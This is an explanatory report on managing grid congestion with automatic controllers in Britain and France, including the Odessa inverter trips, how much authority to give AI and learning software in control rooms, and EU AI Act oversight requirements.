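| Wind farm | Connected | Possible output | Cut under last in, first off | Cut when shared |
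|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2012 | 24 MW | None | 4.8 MW |
| B | 2016 | 18 MW | 2 MW | 3.6 MW |
| C | 2020 | 8 MW | 8 MW | 1.6 MW |

Last in, first off is the most common rule in Britain, according to the *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025) from the Energy Networks Association (ENA), which represents the network companies. It protects early investors. If a fourth wind farm of 10 MW joined, A and B would lose no more than before, and their lenders could count on that. The newcomer would bear all of the extra cut, so at some point joining stops being worthwhile. Sharing the cuts makes late projects easier to finance but increases the losses of early ones. The fourth wind farm would raise everyone's loss from a fifth of their output to a third, and A's loss from 4.8 MW to 8 MW. A company that shares curtailment therefore has to limit how many generators may connect.

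Neither rule is designed to minimise curtailment. As with redispatch in Germany, a plant relieves an overload less if part of its power takes another route, so shutting down the newest wind farm first can waste energy. Some schemes on higher-voltage networks instead rank generators by their effect on the overloaded equipment. This wastes less energy but makes an owner's losses harder to predict.

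### Orkney since 2009

Two 33 kV cable circuits link Orkney, a group of islands off the north coast of Scotland, to the mainland. By 2009 the network was full. Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), the local network company, then developed Britain's first active network management scheme, which allowed another 21.8 MW of renewable generation to connect, according to SSEN's *Orkney Connection Options* (2023). Smarter Grid Solutions, a company that came out of the University of Strathclyde, installed the technology. The Engineer's *Orkney network deploys smart grid* reports that it took five years to go from research to commercial use.

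A network that is full under conventional planning rules still has spare capacity most of the time, because demand varies and wind farms seldom all reach full output together. Those rules do not let generators use that capacity.

The scheme divides the islands into zones, one for each weak point. SSEN runs a public status page on which a zone turns amber when the scheme curtails any generator there and red when it stops one. Another column shows communication problems at generator sites. SSEN's control room staff can switch off all or part of the scheme, but in practice they cannot veto each curtailment.

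By 2012 the scheme had reached its limit too, and SSEN suspended new connections larger than a single installation of 3.68 kW per phase, about the size of a rooftop solar system. It freed a little more capacity in July 2020 after developing the scheme further. By then it had concluded that the islands needed a bigger link to the mainland, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, was considering the case, as its *SSEN Derogation request for Alternative Approach on Orkney* (2018) describes. The proposed link would carry 220 MW, ten times what the software had added. SSEN expects some local bottlenecks to remain even with the new link.

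The 21.8 MW also overstates the benefit, since a turbine at the back of the queue may stand idle in the windiest hours. Heat Smart Orkney (2022), a local heating project, describes curtailment as "last in, first off", so the newest turbines lose the most output. Networks' *Smart Energy in Orkney* reports that high curtailment hurts the economics of existing turbines and hinders new ones. The ReFLEX project set out to use some of the wasted power on the islands with batteries, hot-water storage and car chargers.

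### Flexible connections across Britain

SSEN (2017) told Ofgem that most local network companies in Britain by then offered connections based on active network management. The largest recent figures come from National Grid's distribution business, which serves the Midlands, South Wales and the South West of England. National Grid DSO's *DSO Performance Panel Report* (2026) credits flexible connections, which let the company curtail a customer when the network is full, with bringing forward 306.4 MW of capacity, 14 times what the Orkney scheme first connected.

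National Grid DSO values its flexible connections at £132 million for the year to March 2026. About £51 million of this is connection work that customers did not have to pay for. Most of the rest depends on the assumption that each plant connected two years earlier than it otherwise would have. If plants connected only one year earlier, the benefit would fall by about £40 million. The company wrote the report for a panel that judges its performance, though a consultancy checked the methods.

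The same report credits better planning of network outages with avoiding 835 GWh of curtailment. Planners do this work well in advance. A local controller can share out the capacity that remains during an outage, but it cannot reschedule the outage for a calmer week.

Generators in the older schemes received no compensation for curtailment. Syed and Emhemed, engineers at the consultancy WSP, explain in *ANM* (2023), a report for National Grid, that plants connecting from April 2023 have a yearly limit on curtailment, above which the local network company pays them. The limit does not cover cuts made to protect the transmission system. The yearly limit gives network companies a reason to build more capacity once a scheme is curtailing heavily, which the Orkney arrangement did not.

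### Zone controllers in France

RTE also connects more wind and solar than its lines can always carry, but it compensates owners for what they lose. RTE (2025) explains in its ten-year grid plan that it accepts occasional curtailment so that it can build smaller lines or build them later. *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), by the French energy regulator CRE, reports RTE's estimate that this created room for 18 GW between 2021 and 2024 and saved about €1.8 billion of investment, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year. These figures make the method look better than it is likely to prove, because the 18 GW is room that RTE has offered, and curtailment is likely to rise as wind and solar farms fill it.

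Controllers known as NAZA, short for "new adaptive zone automata" in French, carry out the cuts. Each covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kV network, the level between the long-distance lines and the local networks. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, a presentation for RTE, places them in a middle layer that works in seconds. The layer below is substation protection, which acts within milliseconds. In the layer above, staff and software in a control centre study the whole grid and its forecasts from days to minutes ahead. They take preventive action and send each controller set-points that it has to follow, and the controller corrects deviations on its own.

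NAZA uses model predictive control, in which the controller predicts flows over the next short period from a model of its area. It searches for the series of actions that keeps every line within its limits at the lowest cost, carries out the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation.

Predictive control can avoid unnecessary curtailment. Suppose a line has a 50 MW limit, its flow can rise by 1 MW every ten seconds, and a wind farm needs 30 seconds to respond to an instruction. A simple threshold has to be set at 47 MW to be safe, so a steady flow of 49 MW would trigger a needless cut of 2 MW. A predictive controller can leave the steady flow alone and instruct the wind farm at 47 MW only when the flow is rising that fast. This depends on an accurate model, and a wrong line limit or an outdated response time would introduce errors into every calculation.

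Britain has kept prediction out of such schemes on its transmission system. NESO's *STCP 26-1 Active Network Management* (2023), a procedure agreed with the transmission companies, assigns prediction to the national balancing software, though the parties are to review this as technology advances.

The same mathematics can also handle switching lines and charging batteries. For now CRE describes the controllers as a way to reduce renewable output temporarily, and it wants RTE and Enedis, the main French distribution company, to bring in storage and flexible demand where these are cheaper. RTE contracted 59 MW of flexibility at Perquié, in the south-west, in 2024 but does not expect it to be available before 2029.

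RTE had three NAZA controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. CRE has set targets of ten more in each of 2025 and 2026 and 15 more in each of 2027 and 2028. Meeting these targets would bring the total to 65 by the end of 2028, covering roughly 650 substations.

A controller can only turn down plants that have the equipment to receive its instructions. Most French wind and solar plants on the medium- and high-voltage networks have it, but small solar systems on the low-voltage network do not. Their capacity on Enedis's network rose from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024, and in some places there are now too few controllable plants to clear an overload. CRE says it asked for a solution in 2022 and that RTE and Enedis did not prepare well enough. In 2025 they had to launch tenders and fit control devices to existing systems whose owners volunteered in return for payment.

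### One plant down, another up

Local controllers work on one weak point at a time, so their actions can counteract those of the national control room. Suppose the British example also includes a gas plant with an ordinary firm connection, and the transformer is 20 MW larger to carry its output. Britain has too much power, so NESO pays the gas plant to cut 9 MW. The local scheme then detects 9 MW of spare room on the transformer and gives it to the curtailed wind farms, with B getting back its 2 MW and C getting back 7 of its 8 MW. Britain burns less gas but still has too much power, because the flow through the transformer is unchanged. NESO has paid for a reduction that the rest of the grid never receives.

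Syed and Emhemed simulated almost exactly this. A firm generator cut its output from 20 MW to 11 MW on the system operator's instruction, and the local scheme let curtailed generators produce more. When the instruction ended, the firm generator returned to full output and the flow passed the trim threshold, so the scheme cut the others again, even though each system had done its own job correctly.

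If NESO instead pays the gas plant to produce more while the transformer is full, the instruction also fails, because the scheme turns down a wind or solar farm to make room. ENA points out that the gas plant's owner will rightly expect payment for delivering what NESO ordered, and the owner of the curtailed farm loses revenue.

NESO cannot easily avoid such plants, because it records whether a plant has a curtailable connection, but not whether a plant with a firm connection shares a bottleneck with others that the local scheme curtails. The problem grows as NESO relies more on small plants. Through a service called MW Dispatch, it can already order 49.7 MW of plants on National Grid's local networks to shut down, in an area with eight connection points to the transmission system.

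The cancelling effect could sometimes be useful. If NESO needs inertia, it could pay a synchronous plant behind a full transformer to run and let the local scheme turn down a solar farm. The total flow through the transformer would stay the same, and the grid would gain the plant's inertia. But NESO would need to know which plant the scheme would turn down.

### Holding back the release

Syed and Emhemed assessed a possible remedy paid for by National Grid's distribution business and the system operator. When the system operator instructs a plant to turn down, a signal also goes to the local scheme, which switches automatically to "hold mode". The curtailed generators may then redistribute output among themselves, but their total may not rise above its level when the hold began. When the instruction expires, the scheme releases the generators in the usual order.

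The team ran 20 scenarios on a test system with simulated data. Hold mode prevented most of the cancelling, but it started when the instruction took effect, after the plants had begun to reduce output. In one scenario, two plants together cut 11 MW, and the local scheme gave back about 4 MW, more than a third of the service, before the hold began. Starting the hold when the plants begin to ramp down would fix this, but the local scheme would need data on each plant's ramp rate or start time.

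An early version of the software also caused unwanted curtailment, and its developer had to revise it. The tests covered some partial communication failures but not a complete failure or instructions to increase output. The system operator and the local companies also lacked a practical way to exchange the signals. The team used a text-message function that few control systems support, and the operator and the companies often identify the same plant by different codes.

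Syed and Emhemed put the likely benefit at about £70 million a year, and an earlier study of the same idea put it at £44 million. Both estimates are rough because the team could not get historical figures for curtailment or for how often the system operator turned plants down in these areas. ENA agrees that nobody has enough data on how often the conflicts occur.

### Whose instruction takes priority

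ENA's January 2025 framework proposes "primacy" rules to determine whether NESO or the local network company has priority. Priority depends on whether NESO's instruction would push the local network towards or away from its limit.

| NESO wants | Local network | Priority | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More generation | Full of exports | Local company | It warns NESO, which buys elsewhere |
| Less generation | Full of exports | NESO | The local scheme holds back its release |

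The same logic applies in reverse where a local network is short of capacity to import power. In the first row, giving NESO priority would mean curtailing a solar farm in advance to make room for the gas plant, then replacing the solar farm's output from elsewhere. ENA estimates this would cost about £40 million a year, against £26 million if NESO bought elsewhere from the start. In the second row, NESO's own instruction creates the room, so using it costs almost nothing extra. These estimates leave out the cost of new software and data links, which both rules need.

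The rules would also change what some owners can earn. A gas plant that paid for a firm connection could be excluded from NESO's markets whenever its neighbours fill the transformer. ENA notes that the plant's owner may never have known about this risk. Under hold mode, a wind farm would stay curtailed even when the transformer had room, which its connection agreement may not allow without compensation.

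Britain has been slow to put any of this into practice. In its 2021 flexibility plan, Ofgem asked the industry to have primacy rules in operation by April 2023, when the current price control for local networks began. SP Energy Networks (2023), another local network company, tried one rule with the system operator that year. In April 2026, ENA (2026) told NESO that the companies still needed such rules before they could be more confident in NESO's dispatch plans.

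Ofgem's *Licence modifications to support the Market Facilitator* (2025) gives the job a legal basis by introducing licence conditions that oblige both NESO and the local companies to follow common Flexibility Market Rules. Elexon, which also handles payments in the British electricity market, writes these rules as market facilitator. Its revised plan runs to March 2028 and includes further work on primacy and competing instructions, according to Energy Live News' *Elexon resets flexibility market plan* (2026). The plan does not cover the system operators' own operational decisions.

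Fewer companies have to coordinate in France, since RTE runs both the national control centre and the zone controllers. But most onshore wind and solar plants connect to distribution networks, where Enedis has its own curtailment project, Reflex. The Reflex trial covered ten substations, and the project is due to reach 100 transformers by January 2028. CRE gave the two companies until 1 January 2026 to make Reflex and NAZA compatible, and until 1 September 2026 to publish rules for when both try to curtail the same plant at once.

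## How much authority to give automatic control, and where to put it

The French regulator wants a rule for which of two controllers may curtail a wind farm first, which presupposes that software may act without human approval. Few people object to this on a local network, because the action is simple and a mistake usually wastes some wind power in one area. Engineers disagree about how much to let software decide in a national control room, where a mistake can black out a country.

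### Who should decide

Researchers at the French transmission operator RTE and the American institute EPRI have made some of the strongest claims for AI. According to Behr (2021), in *Wanted*, they warned that grids full of renewable plants, car chargers and customers' own generators will become too complex and fast-moving for human operators. Jeremy Renshaw, then EPRI's AI director, told Behr that operators were "already stretched to the limit".

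Their evidence came from a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which teams write software that keeps a simulated grid from collapsing. The programs learn by trial and error, with a reward for each good choice. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, won the 2020 round. The organisers called its program "superhuman" because, they reported, it handled five tasks at once while the cleverest people manage three. As Behr describes it, they were comparing the program with a general figure for human multitasking, rather than with trained operators facing the same emergencies. The simulated grid also moves in five-minute steps, so the competition tests complicated choices rather than fast ones.

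The organisers wrote that the software should work alongside human controllers, and that it eventually fails in some emergencies that people could probably solve. Renshaw expected widespread adoption of AI to take five to 15 years, and thought it "very optimistic" to expect software to be ready for split-second emergency decisions within five.

A year later, Marot and colleagues, from the same two organisations and from TenneT and TU Delft, described a different job for the operator. They compare it to the change in flying, where pilots stopped steering continuously and became navigators who plan a route for the autopilot to follow. Grid operators would likewise plan the grid's operation hours ahead and intervene when it departed from the plan. The automatic part would have the same three layers as RTE's zone controller scheme. Their main reason is that decisions have become too numerous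 and interdependent for operators to find the best one in real time.

The G-PST Consortium wants operators to supervise automatic systems. It considers tasks that require following a signal or a procedure suitable for automation, and says reactor switching, which Spanish staff did by hand, would be straightforward to automate. It thinks people should still diagnose unfamiliar situations. The consortium argues that transmission networks are too complex and too important to automate fully, and that disasters may be too rare to train software on. EPRI also wrote this document, so the warning that the grid will become too fast for its operators and the proposal to make them supervisors come partly from the same people.

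Their plan gives operators the hardest work and much less practice. The consortium acknowledges this problem and recommends training in how to take over, much as EPRI's plan for Australia did. Marot and colleagues would let software act without an operator's confirmation in two situations: when a fast response is needed, possibly in an emergency, and when an automatic process keeps producing the expected result. A process that runs every five minutes can build up a record of expected results within weeks, but permission to act alone in an emergency has to rest on simulations and tests, because the process may act only once in ten years.

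Others would have software only advise, as TenneT's GridOptions does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a control room. The best argument for this arrangement is that operators know about constraints that the software leaves out. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises the papers on grid operation from the 2026 conference of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. One of those papers, drawing on interviews with European operators, explains that many promising academic methods for rearranging the network fail in practice because they ignore voltage limits, whether staff can carry out the switching, or the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids. An operator can reject a plan for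 any of those reasons.

Operators are less attached to the advisory role than this suggests. Svensson's *Being in Control* (2025) surveyed 15 control room staff at Nordic transmission operators. Nine were optimistic about more automated tools, and 12 expected them to make their work more efficient. Nordic trading periods were shrinking from 60 minutes to 15, and one respondent wrote that staff could not repeat their present manual work every 15 minutes. The Nordic transmission operators are now automating the activation of one type of reserve, which they used to do mostly by telephone.

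The respondents' complaints were mostly about quality. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools, and several described software that arrived with bugs or without proper training. One thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable. Another wondered whether staff would forget the manual procedures. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2023) describes control room staff in the United States as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. The answers from Svensson's 15 respondents suggest that bad experience explains at least some of that hesitation, though the sample is small.

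### At the plant or in the control centre

Engineers also have to choose where to put the automatic control. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about five milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from measuring, calculating and waiting for the next control cycle. Texas sends its regulation signal every four seconds, and on the British grid at low inertia, the loss of a large power source could cut customers off between two such signals if nothing else responded. A dedicated link is much faster. The scheme that protects South Australia's connection to Victoria gets power from the Hornsdale battery in about a quarter of a second, but its designers had to choose the triggering conditions beforehand.

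| | Device at the plant | Zone controller | Central software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds to a second | Seconds | Seconds to minutes, or faster over a dedicated link |
| If communications fail | It keeps working | Plants drop to a preset output, as in Britain | Plants receive no new instructions |
| What it measures | Conditions at its own connection | A few substations | The whole grid, as far as the data reach |
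| Checking it | The rule is simple, but there may be thousands of devices | Each zone needs an accurate model | There is one program to check, but it is complicated |
| How one error spreads | To every device with the same setting | Across the zone, or to every zone with the same software | To every plant it instructs |

Central and local control both failed when South Australia separated on 25 August 2018. AEMO's central software sent wrong instructions because it used another state's frequency. The Hornsdale battery followed its own frequency correctly but helped to trigger the separation, because it had no measurement of the flow on the link.

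Central control of fast events also depends on measurements that share a precise clock, usually from satellites. Oliveira and colleagues ask how well such systems would cope with jamming or loss of the satellite signal. The operators in the G-PST Consortium still list basic questions about controlling large numbers of small plants. They ask what delay and bandwidth the task requires, whether existing communications are good enough, and how to divide control between a centre and the plants.

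Some designs combine the two. In the layered scheme of Marot and colleagues, the centre sets limits and local devices act within them. Oliveira and colleagues describe a project with the Swiss transmission operator in which transmission and distribution companies each optimise their own network. They exchange only data about the boundary between their networks and adjust until their solutions agree. No company needs a model of the whole system, so no single program's failure would stop everything. Because the exchange takes time, the method suits congestion better than a sudden loss of generation.

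### The solar plants near Odessa

Local controllers can also share an error, and the best-documented example is from West Texas. At 11:21 on 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa while a turbine was starting up for a test. The resulting short circuit lasted three AC cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Voltage fell to 54% of normal at one substation and recovered almost at once after the fault cleared. NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, reports the losses that followed in *Odessa Disturbance* (2021).

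| Plants | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| The gas-fired power station | 192 MW |
| Solar plants | 1,112 MW |
| Wind farms | 36 MW |
| Total | 1,340 MW |

The solar plants, some of them as far as 200 miles away, lost almost six times as much output as the power station where the short circuit occurred. Their own inverters, protection and controls reduced the output, and the short circuit did not cut any of them off from the grid. The Texas grid's frequency fell to 59.817 Hz, still above the 59.7 Hz at which relays disconnect large customers who are paid to accept it.

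ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance* (2022) attributes the full 1,340 MW loss to solar and wind, which omits the gas plant's share. It also lists three earlier events in California in which faults reduced solar output by 900 to 1,200 MW each time.

The causes at Odessa differed from plant to plant. Some inverters lost track of the grid's voltage wave when it was disturbed and shut down. Others tripped on a very brief overvoltage. Some paused during the voltage dip, as designed, and the plant's own controller then interfered with their recovery. Each device did roughly what its settings required, within milliseconds and without communications.

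In a larger event near Odessa on 4 June 2022, Texas lost about 2,500 MW, some 1,700 MW of it solar, after another fault at a conventional power station. The total was close to the 2,750 MW loss that Texas uses to set its minimum inertia. This time the causes included protection against excess current and protection that reacts to a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. Relays that react to such jumps had also disconnected small British generators in August 2019.

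NERC traces the 2021 failures largely to weak requirements and weak checking. Most owners knew of its guidelines for solar plants but did not follow them. Auditors checked documents showing that a plant's protection settings lay outside the voltage range in which it must stay connected, but plants still tripped within that range. Several owners had chosen their settings to comply with the standard, so they could not explain what equipment those settings protected. At least one manufacturer had written limits into its inverters that existing plants were unlikely to change. No NERC standard gave grid operators the authority to assess a plant's performance and have faults corrected.

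Central checking beforehand would have helped, but moving the controls to a central computer would not have, because the fault lasted only a twentieth of a second. NERC argues that studies before connection should have revealed all of these problems, if they used simulations detailed enough to represent the inverters' fast controls. Such studies were not common. After small faults, grid operators could also compare each plant's recordings with how it should have responded, and correct a shared setting before a large fault exposes it. In October 2023 the American energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants.

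### Whether speed calls for learning software

The need to act faster than people can is a good reason to let equipment act without approval. It doesn't settle how many actions the equipment may choose from, or whether its rules should come from engineers or a training process. The fastest of the three systems compared here, a battery on the Dynamic Containment curve, acts without approval but has no choice of action. Texas's dispatch software chooses among more than a thousand units, using a calculation that engineers wrote and can inspect. A program from the RTE and EPRI competition also has a wide choice of actions, but it follows a policy that came from training and that nobody wrote down.

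Learning can still save time where a calculation is slow. The Irish security software needs up to five minutes to simulate about 800 faults. In Italy, according to Oliveira and colleagues, engineers ran many such simulations in advance and trained a model on the results. The model quickly sorts live grid conditions by their risk of instability. Learning suits this task because staff can run the full simulation on doubtful cases, and a wrong answer does not switch any equipment.

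The best argument against preferring fixed rules is that they fail in conditions their designers did not foresee, as the scheme that separated South Australia in 2018 did. Marot and colleagues expect new kinds of failure to emerge faster and less predictably than in the past, so operators' ready-made solutions may no longer fit. They recommend teaching operators to reason through new problems in a structured way, which helps only if they have time to do so.

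This reply is partly right, but the Odessa failures were not unforeseen, because similar ones had occurred in California since 2016. Learning software also depends on examples, so an event too rare for engineers to have anticipated is probably missing from its training data too, unless a simulator happens to produce it. The competition's organisers and the G-PST Consortium both say that learning software is hard to rely on in emergencies.

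Engineers can also update fixed rules as conditions change. The relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls too low are an example. Suppose they must relieve the grid of 100 MW and each district uses 20 MW. At night, disconnecting five districts is enough. At noon, if rooftop panels produce 12 MW in every district, disconnecting a district relieves the grid of only 8 MW, and the relays would have to disconnect 13. Software could recalculate the list of districts every half-hour and send it to the relays, and an engineer would have time to review it. The relays would still act in a fraction of a second by a rule that anyone can test.

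Controllers can also adapt continuously within narrow bounds. If engineers cap how far a controller may move a plant's output, even a very bad decision does limited damage. Damage is harder to limit when a program may reconnect lines anywhere on the network, because one switching action can overload equipment far away.

### What grid operators already use

Several of the 84 papers accepted for CIGRE's sessions on system operation describe software that is running on live grids or has passed field tests. The table is based on the summaries by Oliveira and colleagues.

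| Place | What the software does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nagano region, Japan | Models trained on past or simulated cases recommend settings for voltage control | Voltage equipment changes its settings |
| Italy | A trained model rates the risk of instability | Operators decide |
| Italy | A controller measures slow swings between northern and southern Europe | Selected equipment damps the swings automatically |
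| Italy | Predictive control coordinates sources of reactive power | Voltage changes automatically, in field tests |
| France | A monitor detects poorly damped oscillations | Operators receive an alarm and decide |
| Russia and neighbouring grids | A central system coordinates emergency actions | The system acts automatically |

The Nagano controller reduced the number of switching operations for capacitors, reactors and transformer taps, while voltages stayed within their targets. The summary calls the controller's output a recommendation but does not specify whether staff approve each one, so it could be either an advisory tool or a learning system in closed-loop control. In the Italian examples, the trained model informs operators, and the two controllers that act on the grid use established control engineering methods.

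Trained models can also influence dispatch indirectly. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses machine learning to forecast how far supply and demand may depart from plan, and uses that forecast to set how much reserve its market buys. A bad forecast would leave the grid short of reserve or waste money on too much, but staff would have time to notice.

Most of these reports come from the organisations that run the systems, and one of the special reporters works for Terna, the Italian transmission operator, which tested the damping controller. The reports do show that wide-area automatic control is already practical. But the special reporters still asked delegates what validation, robustness and training such functions need before they can move from giving advice to acting automatically, and whether automatic correction is feasible at all.

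### Checking instructions that come every few seconds

A supervisor's veto weakens as the volume of instructions grows. Britain had one balancing action every 13 seconds in June 2026, or about 3,300 in a 12-hour shift. An operator who did nothing but check them, at a minute each, could check fewer than one in four. One operator in the Monash study spent two and a half minutes on a single alarm, and at the British rate another 11 instructions would have gone out in that time.

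Spot checks help only against common errors. If one instruction in 100 is wrong and the operator checks 100 at random during the shift, the chance of finding at least one bad instruction is about 63%. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%. A bad instruction may also have taken effect before the operator finds it.

A supervisor can do more by checking the software's inputs and its total output. In Britain, the engineer approves a target for a whole zone before the software divides it among batteries, and can notice that the target is twice the usual size or that a forecast doesn't match the weather. A second program can check every instruction against fixed limits and show the operator only the exceptions. It needs to use different data, because it would miss an error caused by a wrong battery reading that both programs used.

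Staff also need a simpler automatic system to take over when they switch the software off. At one action every 13 seconds, they would otherwise have to send about 277 instructions an hour, and an engineer who took a minute over each could send only 60. The simpler system could hold every plant at its last safe output. British schemes for curtailing wind farms already do something similar when a wind farm loses contact with the controller. In a national control room, the system would also have to follow demand, so holding every plant at its last output would be safe for only a few minutes.

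Svensson's respondents expected to take over when automatic systems fail and asked for more training in rare events. One doubted that operators wanted to fix bugs and learn exactly how algorithms work. But someone on shift has to know enough to suspect a wrong input, or operators will be late to switch the software off.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight for some of this software. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply, but a system does not qualify just because a grid company uses it. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, stating that power grids, as critical infrastructure, must comply with the Act and therefore need human oversight.

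The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore doesn't cover a traditional relay or a battery following a fixed curve, although these devices act fastest and nobody can stop them in time. It would probably cover a trained model that switches reactors to prevent a voltage collapse. A trained model that only warns operators is harder to classify, because its role in safety depends on how much operators rely on it.

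For high-risk systems, the Act requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. It also warns against trusting automatic output too readily. It does not require a person to approve each action, and it lets the form of oversight depend on the risk and the system's autonomy. Oversight of a controller that acts within a second would have to consist mainly of testing, limits on its actions, monitoring and a safe fallback. Regulators have not yet ruled on whether that is enough.

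These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in service on the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives grid companies a reason to install software early and to hesitate over improving it afterwards.

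*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* describes software that is easier to oversee. Its AI agents translate an engineer's request into grid simulations and summarise the results. The design calls for limits on what each user may do and a traceable record of each step, which an engineer can read before anything changes on the grid.
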